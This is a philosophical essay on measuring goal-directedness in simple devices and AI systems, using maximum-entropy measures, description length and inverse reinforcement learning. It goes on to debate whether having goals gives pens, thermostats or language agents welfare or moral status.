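MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They consider every level of success that a system could have at the goal, from hopeless to perfect. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, because this adds no further assumptions about how the system works. For a single choice, these behaviours are the Boltzmann model with different settings of a reliability β, and the measure is

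MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does. If the system makes several decisions, their terms add up. If the analyst doesn't know the goal, she also takes the maximum over a class of possible goals.

In their example, a mouse can move towards or away from some cheese. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to it, and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller β makes up for it. A mouse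 that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be given a minus sign.

They tried the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area from one square to three, the score of an optimal policy for that target fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that anything is aiming for it. With four squares, the score was 18.9. They also had a neural network search for the goal that fitted best, and those scores stayed between about 32 and 35. With one target square, the search found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual goal, so it had missed the best-fitting goal. They warn that such a search gives only a lower bound on the best score.

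A system with no choices has n = 1, so its highest possible score is log 1 = 0. The score is also zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect. So a pen with one possible action scores zero, which looks like the answer we wanted.

A goal-directedness score of zero does not always show that an object has no goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates this by replacing a mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so acting at random and acting optimally are the same for it, and zero is the only score it could get. A mouse that wanders at random also scores zero, but it could have scored as high as 0.69, so its score counts against the idea that it wants the cheese. An analyst should always report the highest possible score alongside the actual one.

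A pen with two actions causes the opposite problem. If it can roll but always stays on the desk, it scores 0.69 per frame for the goal of being there, as high as the mouse that never misses the cheese. This happens because the measure compares the goal only with random guessing, not with the rule "stay".

### Measures that allow for ability and belief

More recent work has tried to separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

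GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the system's abilities − random performance)

In March and April 2025, researchers asked eight language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They also tested each skill separately, such as estimating the height of a single block, and simulated how well each model would do if it used all its skills fully. Most of the models did worse than that. Models often took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

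For a pen with one action, the actual, random and best performances are all equal, so GD is 0/0, which is undefined. I think this is better than a score of zero, because nobody can mistake it for a finding. But Everitt and colleagues tell the system what its goal is and then measure how hard it tries, so an analyst can't use their formula to find out whether a system that nobody has instructed has a goal.

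Evidence can also come from inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model navigate mazes written out as text, and trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The map was right for about 70 per cent of cells. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct according to the map, so many of the errors may have come from a wrong picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

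The model also picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of attempts at a maze with no door to unlock, and three quarters of its wrong moves there went towards the key. An IRL analyst might well conclude that it values keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They are cautious about the maps, because changing the activity in a single layer of the model did not change its behaviour. Its moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the map.

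Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals inside systems this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers failed to identify a network's task from its raw weights. They think this is because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems, since the networks were very simple and the classifiers used only weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues read the model's activity while it worked.

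Their stronger objection to all these measures is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a measurement only shows how well a model fits the system.

### Moving the pen

Both tests gave misleading results on the film because nobody moved the pen. Suppose an experimenter draws eight cells in a row on the desk, sets the system down once in each cell, and records whether it moves left, stays or moves right. We can compare explanations by their length in bits. A choice among n equally plausible options takes log₂ n bits to specify, and each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability.

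The first example is a small robot that heads for cell 5 from wherever it starts and stays there. A table that lists its action in each cell takes 8 × log₂ 3, or about 12.7 bits. The statement that it wants to be in cell 5 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Both explanations fit the robot's behavior perfectly, so the 9.7-bit difference favors the goal by odds of about 820 to 1.

The pen stays in every cell. The rule "stay" costs log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. No single cell can be the goal of a perfectly competent pen, because a pen that wanted to be in cell 5 would have left the other seven. We could give it a new goal for each placement, always the cell where it happens to be, but that costs 8 × 3 = 24 bits. The rule wins by 22.4 bits, or more than five million to 1. (Each side needs one more bit to say which kind of description it is using, and these cancel out.)

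Another reward explanation is that the pen wants to be in one particular cell but is very bad at getting there. Under the error model from *Agents and Devices*, this explanation takes about 13 bits, far fewer than the eight separate goals, but the rule still beats it by more than 3,000 to 1. If the analyst had allowed only full tables as mechanical explanations, the pen's table would have needed 12.7 bits and the result would have been almost a tie. The test is fair only if it includes the best mechanical description anyone can think of.

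The maximum-entropy measure now separates the two systems as well. If the goal can be any ranking of the cells where the system could end up after its move, the robot gets the maximum of log₂ 3 bits per placement, or 12.7 bits in total. The pen gets zero, though unlike the stone it could have scored up to 12.7 bits. Predicting that the pen will stay in cell 4 rather than move to cell 5 requires ranking cell 4 higher, but predicting that it will stay in cell 5 rather than move to cell 4 requires the reverse. Over all eight placements, no ranking does better than indifference, which makes every move equally likely.

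### Short programs and the goal of staying put

The robot's result depends on using a table as the mechanical description. A short program could also describe its behavior: "go right if you are below cell 5, go left if you are above it, otherwise stay." The number 5 takes 3 bits. If the rest of the program takes 6, the goal's lead falls from 9.7 bits to 6, or 64 to 1. On a line of a thousand cells, a table would need about 1,585 bits, but the program would need about 16 and the goal about 10, so the lead would still be 6 bits.

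Even those 6 bits are doubtful. The goal "be in cell 5" predicts the robot's moves only if we add that it moves towards its goal, and we didn't count the bits needed to say so. If that takes another 6 bits, the two explanations tie. Orseau and colleagues recognise the general problem. If devices can be any program, with a prior that favours short ones, then one of these programs interprets goals, so describing an agent as a device takes at most that program's length in extra bits. This fits with Mindermann and Armstrong's proof that simplicity alone can't pick out the right reward function.

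To fix this, they suggest counting a device's running time as well as its length. But this doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for example by doubling the number of bits counted for each one. They don't derive the doubling from anything, so an analyst who uses it partly chooses the verdict.

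The problem seems less serious when we consider what the short program has to contain. On an open line, "go towards cell 5" is enough. In a maze, that rule gets stuck at the first dead end, and a program that reliably reached the target from anywhere, in many different mazes, would need a way to find routes. We could still call it a device, but its description would include a planner and a target, which are what people who hold the third view were looking for.

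The pen's result weakens for a different reason if the analyst adds "stay wherever you are put" to the list of eight goal cells. This goal takes about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9) to specify, and it fits all eight placements. The rule "stay" still wins, but only by 3 to 1. If the analyst may reward actions as well as places, then "it likes staying" takes the same 1.6 bits as the rule, and the two explanations tie again. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about their own measure: any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of performing its own actions. They avoid this by considering only goals that concern something other than the actions, such as places.

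This restriction is reasonable, but we can also test the new goal. After setting the pen down in cell 3, the experimenter can push it into cell 4. If the pen wanted to stay where she first put it, it should go back, and it doesn't. To save the goal, we would have to say that the pen wants to be wherever it is at the moment. That wish would be met whatever happened to the pen, so it predicts nothing beyond what "stay" already predicts.

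### Whether agency depends on a frame

In each of these examples, the analyst chose the cells, actions, goals and mechanical rules. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no such choice is forced on us, so we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They start from an account on which an agent has four properties, and argue that each depends on a frame.

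An agent has to be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may or may not count the stick as part of herself, depending on what she is doing. In a learning program, we could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only around its last few layers, and the best policy can change with the boundary. For a pen, we have to decide whether to include the hand that holds it.

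An agent also has to be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. But if we look for the source in a causal model, the answer depends on which variables we include, as it did for the pen writing a letter.

The next property is having a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe any system as having one. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" can have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also mention the zero reward in IRL. To decide which of these goals are meaningful, we need a further principle, such as simplicity, maximum entropy or usefulness for prediction, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

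Finally, an agent has to adapt. A retractable pen's point comes out after one click and goes in after the next. The pen adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if we treat it as following one unchanging rule about clicks. Abel and colleagues make this argument about policies in general, and say we must first agree on which changes in behaviour count.

If they are right, whether the tests show that a pen is a device depends on the analyst's assumptions. An analyst could reverse the result for the displaced pen by allowing "stay wherever you are put" as a goal and accepting nothing shorter than a full table as a mechanical explanation. The goal would then take 3.2 bits to describe and the table 12.7, so the odds would favor calling the pen an agent by about 730 to 1.

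This shows that the analyst has to state her frame, preferably before she sees the results. I don't think it shows that every frame is as good as any other. Her new frame includes a shorthand for "the same everywhere" that can be used to describe goals but not rules. If the shorthand can be used for both, explaining the pen by a goal can at best tie with explaining it by a rule in this example. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent can depend on which of two reasonable frames we use, but it doesn't follow that this is true of every system. They also move quickly from the need for a further principle to the claim that the choice of principle is arbitrary. We need a principle to choose between scientific theories too, and most people don't think that choice is arbitrary.

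The comparison with physics helps Abel and colleagues' case less than the name suggests. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train moving at 100 has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. This doesn't make speed a matter of opinion, because an exact rule converts one speed into the other. Nobody has found such a rule for frames of agency, and Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. Until someone provides these, an analyst can at best repeat the test in several frames and report how much the answer changes. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames, which would bring us back to Dennett's standard.

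### What to report when there is no reward

For the displaced pen, an IRL method should report that it found no reward function and give the rule "stay" instead. It should also state that it considered the pen without the hand, over eight placements and three actions, and compared the rule, which takes 1.6 bits, with the best goal among rankings of the cells, which takes about 13. Reporting a reward of zero would be a mistake, because a program that used this reward and assumed noisy choice would predict that the pen moves two times out of three.

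If the pen had only one possible action, or if nobody moved it, the method should report an inconclusive result. It should report "no reward" only if the pen was observed in situations where a system with a goal would have behaved differently. An inconclusive result leaves the analyst's earlier opinion unchanged. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, but someone with experience of pens may reasonably start with much lower odds that a pen has a goal.

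The robot that returns to cell 5 needs another experiment, in which the experimenter swaps its controls, so that the command "left" moves it right, and gives it many rounds to adapt. If it keeps giving its old commands, its table still predicts all eight of them, but the goal of reaching cell 5 now predicts seven of them wrongly. The robot has then failed to adapt, like the rock in the pipe described by Kenton and colleagues. In that case the method should report the robot's rule, and may add that "it goes to cell 5" is a convenient summary while the controls work normally. It should not imply that the reward function will carry over to new conditions, even though that was the main reason for wanting one.

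*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria for agents, includes a scale of purpose whose lowest level is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." That description would suit both the pen and the robot with the fixed table. It might also suit AlphaGo's policy network, but the network's mechanical rule is far too long for anyone to use, and the goal of winning predicts its moves well. The method should therefore report that goal, with a warning that the predictions could fail if the rules change. For example, if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still play for more territory unless someone retrained it.

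## Whether having values in this sense matters morally

If we infer through IRL that AlphaGo's policy network wants to win, we might wonder whether losing is bad for the network, and whether this gives anyone a reason to let it win. Likewise, someone who seriously says that the pen wants to stay on the desk seems to imply that knocking it off makes things a little worse for it.

Philosophers call something a moral patient if it matters morally for its own sake. A man has good reasons not to drop his friend's fountain pen, but they are all about the friend. The pen is a moral patient only if there would still be a reason not to drop it after everyone who used or liked it was gone.

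### From wanting to welfare

Four premises lead to the conclusion that we owe pens and thermostats some consideration:

1. Things go better for something when it gets what it wants, and worse when it doesn't.
2. Something wants a result if we can interpret its behaviour as an attempt to bring that result about.
3. We can interpret the behaviour of a pen or a thermostat in this way.
4. If things can go better or worse for something, we should take this into account when we decide what to do.

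The first premise is the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, call it perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing. One reason they give for it is Fred Feldman's story of Stoicus, a philosopher who wants peace and quiet rather than pleasure, gets exactly that, and dies happy. His life seems to have gone well, which is hard to explain if only sensory pleasure counts.

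The second premise makes it easy for a thing to have desires. It is a loose version of Dennett's view and close to Robert Stalnaker's, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Neither view requires feelings or any particular kind of machinery. In *Complexity is a cop-out*, the blogger jackmastermind, who leans towards a preference-based theory of welfare, therefore asks whether it is wrong to leave the windows open in winter, since this frustrates the thermostat. The blogger rejects the answer "it's too simple". That seems right, because anyone who gives this answer still has to say what the simple thing lacks.

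Dennett would say that the second premise is too permissive. The interpretation also has to explain the thing better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite this condition as the reason that thermometers have no desires. With the condition added, the third premise is false for the pen. It is less clearly false for the thermostat, which Dennett was content to call an intentional system. Someone who follows him on this and accepts the other premises seems to owe the thermostat something. People who think that values require planning or adaptation, or that a pen's purpose belongs to its users, reject the second premise altogether.

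Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest another condition, that we can explain a thing's behavior without mentioning someone else's thoughts about that behavior. We don't credit a marionette with desires, however complex its behavior, because the explanation of each movement includes the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. A pen that is writing a letter also fails this condition, as does a retractable pen when someone clicks it. A pen lying untouched on the desk passes, and a thermostat seems to pass too, since we can explain why it switched on tonight without mentioning anyone's thoughts about its switching on. The condition therefore has to be combined with Dennett's.

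### Desires that do not count

The first premise also needs a restriction. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. It is hard to believe that his life would go better each time he turned one on. The philosopher Chris Heathwood concludes that a disposition to act isn't enough, and that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is genuinely attracted to what she gets.

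Even on the permissive view, the pen is at best like the man with the radios. It is disposed to stay where it is, but nothing about staying appeals to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an attraction is genuine when it results from reasoning towards one's basic goals, so addictions and mere habits don't count. By this standard, the overtrained rat gains nothing from continuing to press its lever. A pen and an ordinary thermostat don't reason towards anything, so they have no desires of the kind that matters.

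Requiring genuine desires to be connected to experience may exclude more than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that under this requirement, a system without experience might have no welfare, however well it plans.

The restriction matters for IRL as well. It would infer that the man with the radios highly values radios being on, and this would predict his behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that filled his house with working radios would do him no good. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) runs a similar risk by using a language model's preferences to study its welfare. Its central assumption is that satisfying preferences is robustly connected to welfare, even in AI. If that is wrong, the experiments may still measure the model's preferences, but not its welfare.

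### Whether there has to be someone who feels

Sentientists hold that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. On this view, a pen or a thermostat has no welfare even if it has desires, because there is no subject who would benefit from having those desires satisfied. Peter Singer, Tom Regan and Joel Feinberg defended versions of this position. If we are right that pens feel nothing, it implies that having values does not make a pen matter morally.

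Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against the view that welfare requires experience. Suppose a woman badly wants her sister to recover from an illness, and the sister recovers while the woman is asleep. When she wakes, she might naturally say that her life had improved overnight, although she felt nothing at the time. If a person's welfare can rise without any change in her experience, they see no reason why a thing without experience couldn't have welfare too. They propose a principle, Simple Connection, on which something is a welfare subject (a thing that has welfare) if and only if it can possess at least one of the goods that make up welfare, such as a satisfied desire.

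They support the principle with a thought experiment about a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Sentientists must say that it has no welfare. Giving it a single unchanging experience, of a plain white visual field, doesn't seem to affect whether its satisfied desires benefit it. Neither does replacing the white field with a constant mild pleasure. So, they argue, it is hard to see how consciousness could make something a welfare subject.

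Veit replied in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026) that these are the wrong kinds of experience. The white field is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so it gives the being nothing to gain or lose. The constant pleasure does make the being a welfare subject, but it is unconnected to the being's desires. If the being instead felt satisfaction when it achieved something it wanted, Veit thinks we would agree that the achievement made it better off.

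He also argues against Simple Connection directly. Health is plausibly one of the goods that make up welfare, and an orchid can be healthy, but he denies that this makes the orchid a welfare subject. In a footnote, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also deny that plants have wellbeing, though they accept that growing is in a sense good for a plant in itself. They therefore need to explain why growth isn't the kind of good that gives a plant wellbeing. The obvious explanation is that the plant doesn't care about growing, but that explanation depends entirely on what it takes to care.

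Because a sleeping person isn't conscious, Veit requires only the capacity for conscious feeling for something to count as a welfare subject. He imagines scientists who print an exact copy of a human being, keep it frozen and destroy it five years later without ever waking it. He accepts the awkward consequence that the copy was a welfare subject, with a welfare of zero. Veit finds this obvious, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that anyone who says it has given up the original reason for requiring consciousness.

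Their dispute is about language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store their observations, goals and plans as text. In one simulated town, an agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the goal unifies a long list of conversations that would otherwise have little in common, much as Bennett required. They conclude that such agents probably have wellbeing. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* replies that the leading versions of the main theories of welfare do not imply this. Neither side thinks the argument extends to pens. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that even earthworms have beliefs and desires, since what earthworms do probably has simpler mechanical or neurological explanations.

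### Robust agency

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, treat agency as a possible route to moral status that does not depend on feeling. They note that some people call anything an agent if it senses its surroundings and responds, which would include thermostats. Others require it to learn and pursue goals, which would include a very simple program that learns to play noughts and crosses. They set aside the view that agency of either kind is enough to make something a moral patient, and look at three more demanding levels:

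- An intentional agent has mental states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do, and these states work together to produce its behaviour.
- A reflective agent can also form attitudes about its own beliefs and desires, and accept or reject them.
- A rational agent can also ask whether its beliefs, desires and actions are justified, and adopt principles to live by.

They suggest a different reason for moral concern at each level. Intentional agents have desires, and may benefit from getting what they desire even if they don't feel the benefit. Some philosophers think we can harm the dead in a similar way, by thwarting desires they had when alive. Reflective agents can also want to have or not have the desires they do, and can care about their relationships with others. Rational agents can make agreements, and in the Kantian tradition they are owed a respect that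 goes beyond compassion.

The pen meets none of these conditions. It has no part that represents where it is or where it ought to be. The thermostat is harder to exclude, because its thermometer registers how warm the room is, its dial sets how warm the room ought to be, and its switch turns the heat on or off in response. If it isn't an intentional agent, either these states are not mental or they don't work together in the right way. Long and colleagues don't define either requirement precisely, and they acknowledge that some philosophers think beliefs and desires require consciousness. If those philosophers are right, intentional agency is not a route to moral status separate from sentience.

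The causal test of Kenton and colleagues could make the requirement more definite. An ordinary thermostat keeps sending its heating signal even when that signal makes the room colder, so its dial doesn't guide it towards the chosen temperature as a desire would. The improved thermostat, which swaps its signals when the room moves further from that temperature, passes the test but has no attitudes about its own goal. The atheist who wishes she didn't still think in terms of meat and dairy is a reflective agent because she has an attitude about her own way of thinking.

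Long and colleagues claim only a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough for moral status and that some AI systems will have such agency by around 2035. They also warn against both denying moral status to things that have it and granting it to things that don't. The second mistake can harm people and animals if it diverts care from them. This risk is easy to overlook with a pen, because keeping one dried-out pen diverts almost no care from anyone.

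Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a practical rule to people who think ethics exists to help us live together. If a new kind of thing has goals that conflict with ours, and institutions could reduce the conflict, we should treat it as having wellbeing unless we find a reason not to. We can't bargain with a pen or a thermostat, and we don't need to, because we can control them directly.

### A good of its own

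A maple tree presumably wants nothing, yet acid rain seems to be bad for it. If acid rain is bad for the tree, welfare doesn't require desires, and a pen might have welfare in the same way a tree does. In *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013), Basl and Sandler argue that a pen could. They distinguish having an interest in something, as a maple has in sunlight, from taking an interest in it, which requires a mind.

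The argument that drought is bad for a maple rests on the historical account of functions, on which roots are for taking up water because natural selection preserved them for doing so. On this argument, anything whose parts have such functions is a goal-directed system, and what helps it reach its goals is good for it, while what hinders it is bad for it. But a pen's parts also exist because of what they do. Manufacturers put caps on pens, for example, because caps stop the ink from drying out. If drought is bad for the maple, then by the same reasoning leaving the cap off is bad for the pen, and a crack in the barrel makes the pen worse off as well as damaging it.

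Basl and Sandler looked for a difference that would let them keep the conclusion about trees and drop the one about artefacts. They thought saying that organisms are alive just restates the distinction without explaining why it matters. Organisms respond to changes and repair themselves, but so do computers, which adjust their fans to stay cool and remove viruses. Being made for someone else's use doesn't prevent a thing from having a good of its own either. People breed dogs to catch rats and blueberry bushes to produce better fruit, but a broken leg is still bad for the dog and alkaline soil is still bad for the bush.

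Basl and Sandler also consider whether an artefact's goals belong to its designer. They imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to give their child a desire to be a musician. The parents' plans explain the goal, but the child is the one who has it. This argument works well for the child because she now wants to be a musician. It is weaker for the pen, which was also shaped by someone's plans but has no desires. Basl and Sandler answer with an imagined organism that engineers have reduced to the few genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. This organism has no desires either, but taking away its nutrients still seems to be bad for it.

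They therefore accept that artefacts have a good of their own. To make this easier to believe, they imagine a world after humans have died out, and suggest that being left soaking in water would still be bad for our cast-iron pans. They add that this settles nothing about how we should treat pans, because something can have a good of its own that makes no moral claim on us. In effect, they reject the fourth premise.

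If the argument about trees also implies that pens have interests, something must be wrong with it, because pens obviously don't. Feinberg and Steve Sapontzis took this to refute the view that things without feelings have interests. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, explains why their reading is tempting. When we say that washing a chef's knife by hand is good for it, we usually mean that it is good for the knife's functioning. Similarly, a cap keeps a pen able to write, which benefits the people who write with it, not the pen.

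Basl still accepts the first reading. Moosavi reports that in 2019 Basl still found it counterintuitive that artefacts have interests, but thought we should be prepared to accept it. By then he was using the point against biocentrism, the view that all living things deserve moral consideration. According to a review of his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he offers biocentrists a dilemma. If they reject the historical account, they can't explain how a tree can have welfare. If they use it to give trees moral status, they must also give that status to many things nobody thinks should have it. So he accepts that artefacts have welfare, and concludes that welfare of this kind isn't enough for moral status.

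Biocentrists have tried to show that organisms have interests of their own and artefacts do not, a claim Basl calls "a central dogma of environmental ethics" in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*. Gary Varner defended the claim by saying that only natural selection, not a designer's choice, can give a thing interests. Moosavi objects that Varner doesn't explain why the kind of selection should matter. Varner's rule would also deny interests to organisms that biologists have designed and engineered, and might grant them to clay crystals, since populations of these can apparently evolve by natural selection.

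Another approach bases functions on how a system maintains itself now, whatever its history. A pen does nothing to maintain itself, so it would have no good of its own. But critics point out that flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves for a while. Moosavi thinks the mistake is to reduce functions to other facts, such as a history of selection. She argues that biocentrists who avoid this reduction can exclude artefacts, but she admits that their argument then has a more limited reach.

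### Very small weights

So far, everyone who wanted to avoid obligations to pens has rejected a premise. The writer Brian Tomasik accepts something close to the whole argument but says that the obligations are tiny. In his Reducing Suffering essay *Do video game characters matter morally?*, which is mainly about characters controlled by software, he argues that these characters differ from animals only in degree. A washer on a string can seem to want to reach the floor, and we can thwart it by putting a table in the way. Searle once objected that if we drop the distinction between real and metaphorical goals, a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth, a conclusion Tomasik accepts.

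Tomasik doesn't think a thing has to be good at getting what it wants for its desires to matter morally. A man's longing to see his dead wife again matters even though he can do nothing to fulfill it. Tomasik also considers using description length to decide when the intentional stance is justified, but he doubts that our ethical intuitions have to follow such an abstract test. A pen could therefore fail every test for having a goal and still have a little moral weight.

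Small weights can add up. Tomasik proposes to measure how bad something is for a creature on that creature's own scale, and then multiply by a weight for how complex the creature is. Some people think that mild pains never add up to anything serious, so he allows a threshold below which suffering doesn't count. He applies the threshold before the weight:

total = sum of wᵢ × Sᵢ, over every creature i whose Sᵢ is above the threshold

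Here Sᵢ is the suffering on the creature's own scale and wᵢ is the creature's weight. Suppose being shot is a 90 out of 100 for a game character, the character's weight is one ten-thousandth of a person's, and the threshold is 10. Each shooting then counts for 0.009, and a billion of them count for as much as the same suffering in 100,000 people. If we applied the threshold after the weight, each shooting would fall below it and the total would be zero.

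In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), Tomasik explains why he thinks no weight is ever exactly zero. He treats consciousness as a concept with a central example, which everything resembles to some degree. A human being might fit the concept 99 per cent, and an electron on the order of 0.01 per cent. He doesn't offer these figures as moral weights, but if he did, the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe would outweigh all living people by a factor of about 10⁶⁶. To avoid this result, we would have to set an electron's weight below about 10⁻⁷⁰, and the theory gives no basis for deciding whether to do so.

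Luke Muehlhauser, who was interviewing Tomasik, objected that we don't use other concepts in this way. We don't call an electron furniture to a very small degree, and someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be even slightly fond of sea slugs, although they are a finite distance from her favourite buildings. Muehlhauser called the general view "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik agreed that nobody talks like this in ordinary life, but said that such cases matter to an agent that tries to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an enormous number of electrons could count for as much as one table.

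His answer gives a reason someone might need a weight for electrons, but no method for choosing it. Tomasik told Muehlhauser that he wasn't sure of the best method, but mentioned counting the lines in a program and comparing animals by their number of neurons or its square root. A honeybee has roughly a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a bee would count for 1/86,000 of a person by number of neurons and about 1/290 by the square root. A pen has no neurons, so it would count for nothing by either measure. In his essay, Tomasik says that such comparisons are "ultimately arbitrary" and that he gives simple things less weight because he has a prejudice in favour of complex ones. Muehlhauser cares about what the parts of a system do, and would give no weight to a giant lookup table like Block's, even if it performed more steps than a human brain.

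Tomasik (2014) also argues, in *Do artificial reinforcement-learning agents matter morally?*, that even someone who thinks a thing is either conscious or not should give some probability to a simple learning program being conscious. This is a better basis for a small moral weight than a degree of consciousness, because evidence can raise or lower a probability. For a pen, evidence can presumably make the probability very low, though multiplying it by enough pens would bring back the problem of the electrons.

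Even if we settled on a weight, we would still need to know what is good for the pen, and the three accounts that fit the retractable pen's behaviour don't help. On the greedy account, the pen gets everything it wants, whether or not anyone clicks it. On the contrary account, it never gets anything it wants, and on the indifferent account, it wants nothing. So on all three accounts, clicking the pen makes no difference to how well it is doing. The accounts differ only on whether destroying the pen would be a harm, a mercy or neither, and we can't settle that by observing its behaviour.
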